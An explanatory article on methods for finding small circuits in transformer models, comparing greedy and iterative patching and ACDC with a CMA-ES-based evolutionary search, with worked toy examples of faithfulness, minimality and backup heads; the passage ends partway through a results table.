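# Evolutionary search and greedy patching for finding small circuits in transformers

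## Circuits, patching and what "minimal" means

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, a circuit is a part of a network that can produce a particular behaviour while the rest of the network is switched off. Researchers look for circuits because a whole model has too many interacting parts to follow, whereas a person can go through a few dozen one by one. Much of the effort therefore goes into making circuits small. Greedy patching does this by removing parts one at a time, while evolutionary search tries many sets of parts and keeps improving the best ones.

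### Attention heads, MLP blocks and circuits

The networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens (in a language model, words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position. Together these lists make up the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a shared communication channel. Every part of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps between layers, the stream at the end is therefore a plain sum:

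final stream = input tokens as numbers + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions it can draw on, uses them to average those positions' contents, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Information about a name at the start of a sentence can reach the last word this way. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the numbers there by a matrix of learned weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

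Each component in the search is one attention head or one MLP block. A circuit is a subset of these components, specified by a mask, which is a list with one on/off choice per component. Many researchers define circuits more finely by also choosing which connections between components to keep. The coarser definition makes it easier for a circuit to perform well, because each component in the circuit keeps all its outgoing connections, needed or not. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) took circuits made of selected connections and restored every outgoing connection of the components involved, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

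The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification. Working backwards from the output by hand, Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a further group copies the remaining name to the output. The count excludes the MLP blocks, which were all left running. When Wang and colleagues switched off every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so a search that also had to account for MLP blocks would count more components for the same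 behaviour.

### Switching components off

In patching, researchers switch a component off by replacing its output with a stand-in value that carries no information about the current input, and let the rest of the model run as usual. Many papers call this ablation, or reserve "patching" for one kind of stand-in, but the operation is the same, and the important choice is which value to use.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but a poor one. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may depend on an earlier component's average output as a constant offset, so replacing it with zero can disrupt parts of the model that have nothing to do with the component under test. They found the results of zero patching noisy. In the experiments of *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero patching also required keeping more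 components in the circuit to maintain performance.

Mean patching replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever is constant. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider this desirable because it isolates the task from things like general grammar processing. It also means that the choice of reference set matters. For the "Mary and John" task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is most of what the model needs to answer.

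Resample patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different input, usually a corrupted version of the current one, such as the same sentence with other names. The replacement is therefore a value the component really produces, but the corrupted input partly defines the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of a corruption that swaps one name for a random one. The circuit then has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is a different task from finding the indirect object. Other replacements include optimal ablation, listed in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses whichever constant does the least damage to the model's predictions.

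Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven well-known studies and found that no two were alike, and that seemingly insignificant changes in procedure could change a circuit's score substantially. So a statement like "this behaviour needs 50 components" means little without knowing what replaced the other components, and a comparison of two search methods is only fair if both use the same replacement.

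### Faithfulness and completeness

The basic test of a circuit is to patch everything outside it. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is faithful. Let m be some score for the behaviour, M the full model, C the circuit with everything else patched, and ∅ the model with every component patched. The crudest measures of faithfulness are the gap |m(M) − m(C)| and the ratio m(C) / m(M).

Wang and colleagues used the logit difference as their score, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw number a model gives each possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. GPT-2 small averages 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The circuit scores 0.46 lower, which is 87% of the full model's score.

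Both measures ignore how well the model does with everything switched off. Mueller and colleagues therefore use a normalised version:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully patched model, and 1 means that it matches the full model. This correction can determine whether a result is meaningful. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Arco van Breda and Erman Acar (2026) searched for circuits in a symbolic regression transformer, which takes a table of numbers and writes a formula that fits them. Their score was the share of test formulas for which the right symbol was among the model's three most likely. For the sine symbol under mean patching, the full model scored 1.00, the fully patched model 0.00, and a circuit of 57 components 1.00. For addition under resample patching, however, the fully patched model still scored 0.99, so nearly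 any circuit would have looked faithful on the uncorrected score.

Completeness turns the test around: patch the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. If the circuit contains everything that the behaviour depends on, the behaviour should disappear. Writing M∖C for the full model with the circuit patched out, the condition is

m(M∖C) ≤ δ

for some low threshold δ, which van Breda and Acar set at 0.25. Their sine circuit passes easily, with a score of 0.00 once it is gone. Barez and colleagues put the same idea as a ratio, 1 − m(M∖C) / m(M), and call it necessity. (They use "completeness" for something else, namely how much of the behaviour an explanation covers.)

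Wang and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which the circuit and the full model must stay close to each other whichever subset of the circuit is removed from both. They could not check every subset of 26 heads, so they tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of related heads gave small gaps. But when they searched for bad cases by adding heads to the subset one at a time to widen the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score. They acknowledge that their circuit is incomplete by this standard.

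Completeness also conflicts with smallness. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the same answer and either is enough. One route by itself is faithful but incomplete, because patching it out does no harm while the other route still produces the answer. Both routes together are complete, but any single component can then be removed without loss. No circuit in such a model is faithful, complete and free of removable parts all at once. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues patched all the heads that copy the name to the output, the score fell by only 5%, because backup heads did the copying instead. A search that rewards only faithfulness and small size will tend to drop backups, which is reasonable if the aim is to find a sufficient mechanism, but not if the aim is a full account of the behaviour.

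### Three senses of "minimal"

Faithfulness alone is trivial to achieve, since the full model is perfectly faithful to itself. What makes a circuit interesting is that it is small, and here the literature uses one word for several different properties. Fix a threshold, and call a circuit sufficient if it is faithful enough to pass. Then:

- A one-step minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit from which no single component can be removed. Removing several at once might still work.
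- An irreducible circuit is a sufficient circuit with no smaller sufficient circuit inside it.
- A smallest circuit is a sufficient circuit with the fewest components of all.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call one-step minimal circuits locally minimal, irreducible circuits subset-minimal, and smallest circuits cardinally minimal. Every smallest circuit is irreducible, and every irreducible circuit is one-step minimal, but neither statement holds in reverse.

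Four components are enough to see why. Take a toy model whose score is the sum of its components' contributions: A adds 10, B adds 4, C subtracts 10 and D adds 6. The full score is 10. A patched component contributes 0, and a circuit counts as sufficient if its score is within 1 of the full model's. Of the 16 possible circuits, three pass:

| Circuit | Score | One-step minimal | Irreducible | Smallest |
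|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 10 | yes | no | no |
| B, D | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| A | 10 | yes | yes | yes |

When one component is removed from the full model, the score is 0 without A, 6 without B, 20 without C, and 4 without D. Every removal fails, so a method that only removes one component at a time keeps all four, although A can do the job alone. The problem with the circuit of B and D is harder to notice. Neither component is superfluous, yet the circuit is twice as large as it needs to be, which one can only discover by looking at a component outside it.

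The search gets stuck in the toy model because C works against the answer and so has to be removed together with another component. Real models also contain components like C. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that consistently push the output away from the correct name. Real searches might therefore get stuck in the same way, though this doesn't show that they often do. Hadad and colleagues construct a similar case from a six-part logic network, where a three-part circuit fails if any single part is removed but still works if two particular parts are removed together.

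Papers that describe circuits as minimal don't all test the same property. Van Breda and Acar use the one-step sense of minimality, which they test by patching each component of the circuit individually. Wang and colleagues use a looser criterion, under which a component belongs in the circuit if removing it matters after some other set of components has been removed. A circuit containing both routes of the two-route model would pass this test. Neither criterion rules out a much smaller circuit elsewhere.

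A smallest circuit need not be unique either, or the only correct description of what the model does. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models of different sizes on a simple copying task, varying how common the copied tokens were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits differed in structure but performed the same computation in tests. Finding a smaller circuit is therefore a measurable success for the search, but weaker evidence of having found *the* mechanism.

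### The size of the search

The certain way to find a smallest circuit is to try every mask. With d components, each either on or off, there are 2^d of them. The encoder that van Breda and Acar searched, the half of the model that processes the table of numbers, has 117 components, which gives

2^117 ≈ 1.7 × 10^35

possible circuits. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about five billion billion years. And each test is far from free, because it means running the patched model on a whole set of examples, a hundred formulas in this case.

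Any practical method can test only a tiny fraction of the possible masks, and methods differ in how they choose which ones to test. Iterative patching, the greedy algorithm that van Breda and Acar used as their baseline, starts from the full model and goes through the layers, removing components one at a time. Their own method uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples whole masks and shifts its sampling towards the better ones. It can therefore change many components in a single step, as the toy model requires, but it tests a great many masks that it then discards. The two searches can be compared by the size of the working circuits they find and the computation they need.

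## How greedy patching removes components one at a time

Greedy patching goes back to two methods from 2023. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), published in April, automatically cuts connections one at a time and checks whether the model can still do its task, which researchers had previously done by hand. Iterative patching, which followed in November, applies the same test to whole components. This is coarser but takes far fewer tests.

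### Iterative patching

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months, and whether it uses the same components for all three. They searched over the model's 156 components, which are 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. For "1 2 3", the score is the logit of the right answer, "4", minus the logit of the last number shown, "3", as a percentage of the same difference in the full model. Patching replaces a component's output with its average over corrupted prompts such as "8 1 4", which contain numbers but no sequence to continue.

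The search, which Lan and colleagues call iterative pruning, goes as follows:

1. Put all components in the circuit and choose a threshold T. Lan and colleagues used 80%.
2. Start at the last layer. Patch its MLP block and measure the score. If the score is still at least T, remove the block for good; otherwise put it back.
3. Do the same with each attention head in the layer, then move to the layer before, and so on down to the first layer. This is the backward sweep.
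4. Go through the layers again from first to last, this time testing the heads of each layer before its MLP block. This is the forward sweep.
5. Keep alternating the two sweeps until one of them removes nothing.

Everything removed so far stays patched during each new test. With m for the score, M for the full model and C for the current circuit, the rule is to remove component c if

m(C∖c) / m(M) ≥ T

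This rule only guards against a score that is too low, so removals that raise the score always pass. Take again the toy model in which A adds 10 to the score, B adds 4, C subtracts 10 and D adds 6. The full score is 10. Suppose that the components sit in four successive layers and that T is 90%, so that a circuit needs a score of at least 9:

| Sweep | Component tested | Score without it | Decision |
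|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | D | 4 | keep |
| Backward | C | 20 | remove |
| Backward | B | 16 | remove |
| Backward | A | 6 | keep |
| Forward | A | 6 | keep |
| Forward | D | 10 | remove |
| Backward | A | 0 | keep, then stop |

The search finds the smallest circuit, A alone. With the two-sided limit used earlier, it could not remove any of the four components. The example also shows why the search needs more than one sweep. D was needed only while C was lowering the score, so it could be removed once C was gone, but a single sweep would have kept it and returned A and D.

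The final circuit is always one-step minimal because the last sweep tests every remaining component against it. If the search stops early, the circuit may not be minimal in this sense. Lan and colleagues ran only one backward sweep on the larger Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks, and found that this was enough to locate the most important components.

The threshold limits the total drop in score across all removals, and the search uses nearly all of that margin. The three circuits in GPT-2 small kept 81.0%, 81.1% and 80.3% of the full score, just above the 80% limit. A component whose removal lowers the score by five percentage points can therefore be removed if the search reaches it early, but has to stay if earlier removals have already brought the score close to the limit.

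### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and connections between them as edges. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node, it tries cutting the incoming edges one by one. A cut edge carries the value it would have had on a corrupted prompt, while the sending component's other edges are left unchanged.

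To measure the damage, ACDC uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full model's probabilities for the next token with the circuit's:

KL(M ‖ C) = Σ p_M(y) · log( p_M(y) / p_C(y) ), summed over all tokens y

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. ACDC averages it over the prompts and cuts edge e for good if

KL(M ‖ C∖e) − KL(M ‖ C) < τ

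This measure has the advantage of not requiring anyone to specify the right answer. It also penalises a circuit for doing the task better than the full model. When Conmy and colleagues ran an early version on the "Mary and John" task with the logit difference as the score, the score moved between 1.5 and 5.0 during a single run. KL divergence was the most reliable of the measures they tried, though not the best on every task.

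The threshold τ limits the damage done by each cut, whereas T in iterative patching limits the total. A hundred cuts that each do slightly less than τ of damage can add up to almost 100τ, so the user only learns at the end how faithful the circuit is. In a small model that completes Python documentation, a τ of 0.005 left 258 of 1,377 edges and a KL divergence of 0.33. Raising τ to 0.095 left only 34 edges but increased the divergence to 1.2.

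ACDC did well at recovering circuits that people had already worked out by hand. When the task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had identified. On the "Mary and John" task, one run returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found.

Lan and colleagues describe their method as a simplified, coarser variation of ACDC. After removing components, they also go through the remaining connections one at a time, so their component search is a first filter that takes little compute.

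### Why the order of removals matters

Suppose that a behaviour survives if component a is in the circuit, or if b, c and d all are:

a OR (b AND c AND d)

Suppose a model can perform a task using either component a alone or components b, c and d together. If greedy patching tests a first, it removes a, because the other three are sufficient. It then cannot remove b, c or d, so it ends with three components. If it tests a last, it removes b, c and d without any loss and ends with a alone. Both results are irreducible, but one is three times the size of the other. Further sweeps do not help, because greedy patching never restores a component it has removed.

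If components were tested in a random order, the bad outcome would occur only a quarter of the time, because it requires a to come before all the others. If the longer route had k components, the chance would be 1/(k + 1). But iterative patching sweeps backward through the layers, so if a is in the last layer and the others are in earlier layers, it always tests a first.

The result depends on the order of removal because each test takes place in the circuit left by earlier removals, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains for ACDC. Even the order of heads within a layer can matter, although their numbering is arbitrary. On one task, Conmy and colleagues got better results by testing lower-numbered heads first, the reverse of their usual order. Lan and colleagues also report several slightly different circuits with similar scores for the same task, although most contained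 the same important heads. The order seems to affect a circuit's minor components more than its core.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify the ways components combine as three types of logic gate: AND, OR and ADDER. They built each gate in a tiny transformer with two attention heads feeding an MLP block. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER gate, where one head outputs 1.5. The MLP block computes ReLU(x − 1) for AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for OR, and ReLU(x) for ADDER, where x is the sum of the two heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

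| Gate | Both heads on | One head on | Both heads off | Greedy patching keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | both heads |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | the head it tests last |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | both heads |

The order of removal matters for an OR gate, and the case of a against b, c and d is an OR gate with an AND gate as one of its inputs. Greedy patching keeps only one input of an OR gate, but that is still better than keeping none. Faster methods miss both inputs because they estimate the effect of every connection at once, with all the others switched on, and neither input matters while the other is present. Greedy patching avoids this by measuring again after each removal.

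Chen and colleagues sorted the edges that ACDC found on the "Mary and John" task by gate type. The inputs to OR gates nearly always came from heads with the same function, which suggests that these heads are backups for one another. The inputs to AND gates usually came from heads with different functions. For example, one type of head needed information both from heads that detect a repeated name and from heads that look at the previous word.

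They also estimated how much OR gates make the results vary by extracting 30 circuits with different random seeds and counting the edges on which each pair differed. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the "Mary and John" task, ordinary ACDC runs differed on about 22 more edges, only about 2% of the circuit, than runs of a modified version that keeps all inputs of an OR gate. The excess was about 90 edges for a method that learns all the on/off choices together by gradient descent, so this instability also occurs outside greedy search.

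The modified version adds a second test in the opposite direction, which starts with corrupted values everywhere and restores the clean ones. In this test, either input of an OR gate is enough to switch the output on. Combining both tests made circuits more complete and left them about as faithful, but it does not help find the smallest circuit, because that circuit leaves out backup components.

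### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that do little until the three name movers, the heads that normally copy the right name, are switched off. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes the effect of removing a component hard to interpret. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that without the name movers, the eight backups roughly tripled their direct contribution to the logit difference, from 0.57 to 1.68, and the total fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Switching off the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

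Greedy patching can therefore leave either group in the circuit. If the search tests the backups while the name movers are running, the backups look useless and it removes them. If it tests the name movers first, it could remove all three under an 80% threshold, since 2.29 is 89% of 2.57. The resulting circuit would be sufficient for the task, but it would misrepresent how the model normally does it, because it would depend on heads that play only a small part in the intact model.

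Conditional Co-Ablation (CoAx) is a way to find such backups. The user supplies a set S of components that are known to matter, and CoAx measures how much more important every other component u becomes once S is gone:

growth(u) = effect of removing u when S is already off − effect of removing u from the intact model

The effect is the size of the change in the model's logits, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. The subtraction matters because some components are important whether or not S is present, and these are not backups.

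Gong and colleagues gave CoAx the three name movers and had it rank the other 141 heads. They scored the ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen backup comes above a randomly chosen other head, so that 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect:

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best method that uses only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
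| CoAx | 0.941 |

The low score in the first row shows that a single removal reveals little about a backup. As a check, Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage when removed. The score dropped to 0.40, so CoAx had found backups for the name movers rather than heads that react to any disturbance.

The top eight heads in the CoAx ranking also helped compensate for the loss of the name movers. When Gong and colleagues switched off the name movers and prevented these eight from changing their output in response, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Adding the eight to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, where incompleteness is the gap between how the circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers. The version without the subtraction cut incompleteness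 further, to 0.18, but switching off the heads it chose was a poorer match for switching off the known backups.

The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. In eleven of twelve further tests, the CoAx ranking agreed with a direct measurement of repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. CoAx could show what a greedy search has left out, but it needs a starting set S, so it does not replace the search.

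### Components that cancel each other

Suppose that component p adds 1 to some number in the residual stream, component q subtracts 1 from it, and a later component works properly only if the number is close to zero. The behaviour is intact with both p and q or with neither, but it fails if only one of them is removed. Greedy patching removes one component at a time, so it keeps both regardless of the order or the number of sweeps, even though together they contribute nothing to the result.

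This trap is harder to escape than the one in the model of A, B, C and D. In that model, C lowered the score directly, so a rule that accepts higher scores could remove it and continue. In this case, removing either component alone lowers the score, so a search that removes one at a time must accept a circuit that fails the test before it can remove both. A search could test pairs as well as single components, but the 117-component encoder that van Breda and Acar studied has 6,786 pairs and 260,130 groups of three, and the size of the group to remove isn't known in advance.

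It is unclear how often this happens in real models. Lan and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to speed up their search on Llama-2-7B by removing all the heads of a layer at once. They warn that the gain from removing harmful heads can offset the loss from removing important ones, making the whole layer seem dispensable. This is an error when the goal is to find every important head, and they did not use the shortcut for their published results, although in their trials it did not miss the most important heads and often gave comparable results. Removing such a layer could still help someone looking for the smallest circuit that passes the test, and the one-at-a-time rule might never have found that removal.

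The best-documented harmful components, the heads in GPT-2 small that push the output away from the right name, don't seem to block the search. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC removed these heads unless the threshold τ was very small, around 0.004. At that threshold, the circuit grew to 443 edges and included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. With the logit difference as the score, ACDC never kept the harmful heads.

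### What greedy patching does well

The main advantage of greedy patching is that it needs few tests. For an encoder with 117 components, the first sweep takes 117 tests, and later sweeps take fewer because fewer components remain. In the worst case, when each sweep removes only one component, the total is 117 + 116 + … + 1 = 6,903 tests, compared with about 10^35 possible circuits. Searching over edges takes longer. The ACDC run that found nine heads took eight minutes on one graphics processor, but runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

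The method is also simple to set up. The user chooses a threshold and an order, in addition to the score and stand-in values that any search of this kind needs. It is still useful, too. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, ACDC recovered more of the known edges than a new graph-learning method when circuits were limited to the size of the known one. Van Breda and Acar, who criticise iterative patching for locking in early mistakes, still run it at the end of their own evolutionary search to remove any leftover components, though it rarely finds any.

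Finally, greedy patching can record a reason for every decision. A score shows that the circuit still worked after each removal, and the last sweep shows how much the score would fall without each remaining component. For example, Lan and colleagues report that removing one head in GPT-2 small's fifth layer from the combined circuit for their three tasks lowers the score by 33% on numerals and 73% on months. Such figures can help a researcher decide where to look next. The reasons for removals need more careful interpretation because they hold only for the circuit at that point in the search. In the case of a against b, c and d, a search that began with a would record that removing it did no harm, although a could have produced the behaviour alone.

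## How CMA-ES searches over on/off choices

Unlike greedy patching, an evolutionary search tests whole masks, which can differ in dozens of places. Van Breda and Acar call their version PATCHES, short for Probabilistic Algorithm for Tuning Circuits through Heuristic Evolution and Search. It relies on CMA-ES, which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier introduced in 1996 for problems whose unknowns are real numbers, so PATCHES must translate real numbers into on/off choices. This causes some problems.

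### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy searches for the real numbers that minimize a fitness function. It uses only the fitness of the points it tries, without a gradient. This suits circuit search because an on/off choice has no gradient.

The simplest evolution strategy, the (1+1)-ES, works with one point at a time. It adds random Gaussian noise to the point and keeps the result if the fitness is no worse. In the version that Hamano, Uchida and Shirakawa (2026) analyse in *Convergence Analysis of Evolution Strategies for Mixed-Integer Optimization*, each success multiplies the size of the noise by some α above 1, and each failure divides it by α^(1/(s−1)). On average, the noise stays the same size when one attempt in s succeeds, grows when successes are more frequent, and shrinks when they are rarer.

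CMA-ES replaces the single point with a set of candidates drawn from a Gaussian distribution with one dimension per unknown. The distribution has a mean, an overall width σ (the step size), and a covariance matrix Σ that sets its shape. The diagonal of Σ holds each variable's variance, and the other entries show which variables tend to move together. If the entry for two variables is positive, candidates that are high on one are usually high on the other.

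### One generation of CMA-ES

The equations below follow Hansen's (2016) tutorial, *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, which uses m for the mean and C for Σ. Let d be the number of variables and K the number of candidates per generation.

1. **Sample.** Draw K candidates x = mean + σ·y, where each y comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ. At the start, Σ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all variables vary independently.

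2. **Rank.** Sort the candidates by fitness and give the best half weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The weight of the candidate in place i is proportional to ln((K + 1)/2) − ln i, and the weights add up to 1. With 40 candidates, the best one gets 17% of the weight and the twentieth only 0.1%.

3. **Move the mean.** Average the selected steps and shift the mean by the result:

   ȳ = w₁·y₁ + w₂·y₂ + …

   mean ← mean + σ·ȳ

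4. **Update the evolution paths.** These are running totals of recent moves, in which older moves gradually fade:

   p_σ ← (1 − c_σ)·p_σ + √(c_σ(2 − c_σ)·μ_eff) · Σ^(−1/2)·ȳ

   p_c ← (1 − c_c)·p_c + √(c_c(2 − c_c)·μ_eff) · ȳ

5. **Update the covariance matrix:**

   Σ ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)·Σ + c₁·p_c·p_cᵀ + c_μ·(w₁·y₁·y₁ᵀ + w₂·y₂·y₂ᵀ + …)

6. **Update the step size:**

   σ ← σ · exp[ (c_σ/d_σ) · (‖p_σ‖/E − 1) ]

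The constants c_σ, c_c, c₁ and c_μ are learning rates, and d_σ damps changes in σ. μ_eff is the effective number of candidates contributing to each move. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, or about 11 when K is 40. E is the average length p_σ would have if the ranking were random, which is close to √d.

CMA-ES sets the step size by comparing the length of the path made by its successive moves with E. If the moves point in similar directions, the path is longer than E, and CMA-ES takes larger steps to cover the same distance faster. If the moves cancel out, the path is shorter than E and the steps shrink.

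In the covariance update, y·yᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of entries in y. Two variables that both rose or both fell in a successful candidate have a positive product, which makes similar joint moves more likely later. These products are the same for y and −y, so they don't show which way the candidate moved. The path p_c restores some of that information, because moves in a consistent direction build up in it while back-and-forth moves cancel.

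Hansen's full algorithm also pauses the update of p_c when p_σ is unusually long. By default, it gives the worst half of the candidates negative weights in the covariance update, which makes steps like theirs less likely.

Van Breda and Acar's appendix gives simpler equations, which can't be quite what their program ran. They use a single rate, c_cov, in place of c₁ and c_μ. They omit μ_eff from both paths and E from the step-size rule, and put 1/d_σ outside the exponential. The printed step-size rule would compare the length of p_σ with 1, although a length of about 3.2 is normal with 117 components and Hansen's default weights. The step size would then grow roughly eightfold every generation, even if the fitness were pure noise, and the masks would never become much better than coin flips. Since PATCHES did find small circuits, the program presumably used the standard equations.

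### From real numbers to masks

PATCHES gives every component a number between 0 and 1. It removes the component from the circuit if the number is above 0.5 and keeps it otherwise. A list of 117 numbers thus defines a mask, and the list's fitness combines the size of the resulting circuit with a penalty for poor performance.

Van Breda and Acar call each number an exclusion probability, but no chance is involved once CMA-ES has drawn it: 0.51 and 0.99 both remove the component. The actual probability of removal depends on the whole cloud. If s is the current spread of the component's number (σ times the square root of its variance in Σ), then

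chance of removal = Φ( (mean − 0.5) / s )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

The settings are as follows:

| Setting | Value in PATCHES |
|---|---|
| Starting mean | 0.5 for every component |
| Candidates per generation | 40 |
| Generations | 250 |
| Covariance matrix | disabled for the first 10 generations |
| Starting spread | 0.1 in the main text, 0.5 in the appendix |
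| Final step | iterative patching |

The mean starts at 0.5, so every component initially has an even chance of removal. The first masks therefore keep about 58 of the 117 components, give or take five or six. Many of these random circuits may not work at all, unlike the full model from which greedy patching starts.

Hansen's default for 117 variables is 18 candidates per generation. A larger number usually makes CMA-ES more robust and better at searching widely, but slower to converge. Van Breda and Acar chose 40 after preliminary tests, as the best compromise between computing time and circuit quality. They disabled the covariance matrix at first to keep the early candidates diverse.

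The discrepancy between the two figures for the starting spread hardly matters, because the mask depends only on which side of 0.5 each number falls. If the starting spread is five times as large and the random draws are the same, every number lies five times as far from 0.5 but on the same side. The first masks, their ranking and all later masks are therefore identical.

This argument assumes that the search leaves numbers below 0 or above 1 alone. Because a Gaussian distribution has no limits, about a third of the first numbers fall outside this range when the spread is 0.5. Van Breda and Acar don't report what PATCHES does with them. Hansen advises against simply moving such numbers to the nearest limit before the updates, because this can make the step size grow without bound or shrink too fast. A mask doesn't need limits, since 1.3 removes a component just as 0.9 does.

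After the last generation, PATCHES runs iterative patching on the circuit it has found. This rarely makes the circuit smaller, so CMA-ES usually reaches a one-step minimal circuit by itself. But only the final patching can guarantee this, because random sampling may never test the removal of a particular component from the best circuit. Neither CMA-ES nor patching guarantees the smallest possible circuit. Hansen notes that CMA-ES can also end up in a local optimum, and recommends restarting it independently with more candidates each time.

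### A generation by hand

In a hypothetical model with four components, R produces the behaviour, S does nothing, and P and Q cancel each other out, so a working circuit has to contain both or neither. Greedy patching would end with P, Q and R.

Let the fitness be the number of components in the circuit, plus 100 if the behaviour fails. Lower is better, and the best possible circuit, R alone, scores 1. All means start at 0.5 with a spread of 0.1, and the first generation has four candidates:

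| Candidate | P | Q | R | S | Circuit | Works? | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.46 | R, S | yes | 2 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.58 | P, Q, R | yes | 3 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 | Q, R | no | 102 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | P, R, S | no | 103 |

Candidate 1 removes P and Q together, which greedy patching can't do. CMA-ES didn't have to learn anything about the pair first, because at the start every candidate has a one-in-four chance of removing any two given components.

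Candidates 1 and 2 form the best half, with weights of 0.80 and 0.20. The new mean for P is therefore 0.80 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.44 = 0.58. The path p_σ started at zero and is still shorter than E, so σ falls slightly, from 0.100 to 0.092. With Hansen's default rates and no negative weights, the next generation looks like this:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mean | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
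| Chance of removal | 82% | 65% | 14% | 43% |

The chance of drawing R alone has risen from one in sixteen to about one in five. The update also changes the covariance matrix, raising the correlation between P and Q from 0 to about 0.03. P and Q were both above the old mean in candidate 1 and both below it in candidate 2, so the product of their deviations is positive for each candidate. Nearly all of the progress in this generation comes from the change in the mean.

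A real search is much noisier because a candidate's rank depends on all 117 choices at once. A mask can drop a cancelling pair and still rank near the bottom because it also dropped something essential. CMA-ES relies on these effects averaging out over many candidates. The right combination is rarer when more components have to change together. For example, a random first-generation mask has a 1 in 32 chance of removing five given components.

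### Small moves that change nothing

CMA-ES normally improves a solution through small adjustments, but under PATCHES's encoding most small adjustments have no effect. The mask changes only when a component's number crosses 0.5, so a move from 0.30 to 0.45 leaves both the mask and the fitness the same.

A shrinking spread can freeze a choice. If the mean for some component is 0.30, most candidates keep it. With a spread of 0.1, 2.3% of candidates remove it, or about one per generation of 40. If the spread falls to 0.05, only about one candidate in 30,000 removes it, or one in roughly 800 generations. In a run of 250 generations, the component will almost certainly stay, whether or not the circuit needs it. As long as every candidate keeps it, the ranking can't compare circuits with and without it, so removal can't be favored even if it would be better.

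Hamano, Saito and colleagues (2022) observed this failure in *CMA-ES with Margin*, on test problems where half the variables were real numbers and half were on/off choices. They first tried Hansen's older remedy, which adds random jumps to variables that are about to freeze. In a typical failed run, the spread of the on/off variables shrank while their means were far from the cut-off, and the jumps became too short to reach it. Hansen had already warned that his remedy was unsuitable for on/off variables.

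In their simplest test, which they call SphereOneMax, the search has to bring all the real numbers to zero and switch on all the binary variables. SphereLeadingOnes is harder because a binary variable counts only if all those before it are on. These are the numbers of successful runs out of 100:

| Test | Variables | Random jumps | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereOneMax | 20 | 83 | 100 |
| SphereOneMax | 40 | 62 | 100 |
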